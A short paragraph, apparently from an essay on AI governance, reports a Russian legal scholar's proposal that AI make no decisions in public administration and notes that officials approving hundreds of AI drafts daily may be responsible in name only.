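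Talia Khabrieva, who heads the government's institute of legislation and comparative law, proposed that AI should not make any decisions in public administration, according to Kulikov (2026), in *Правоведы предложили закрепить три правила применения ИИ властью*. This would keep an official responsible for every decision. But an official who has to approve two hundred AI drafts a day may be responsible in name only, so the rule would work only if the agency gave its staff enough time to question the drafts and reject them.
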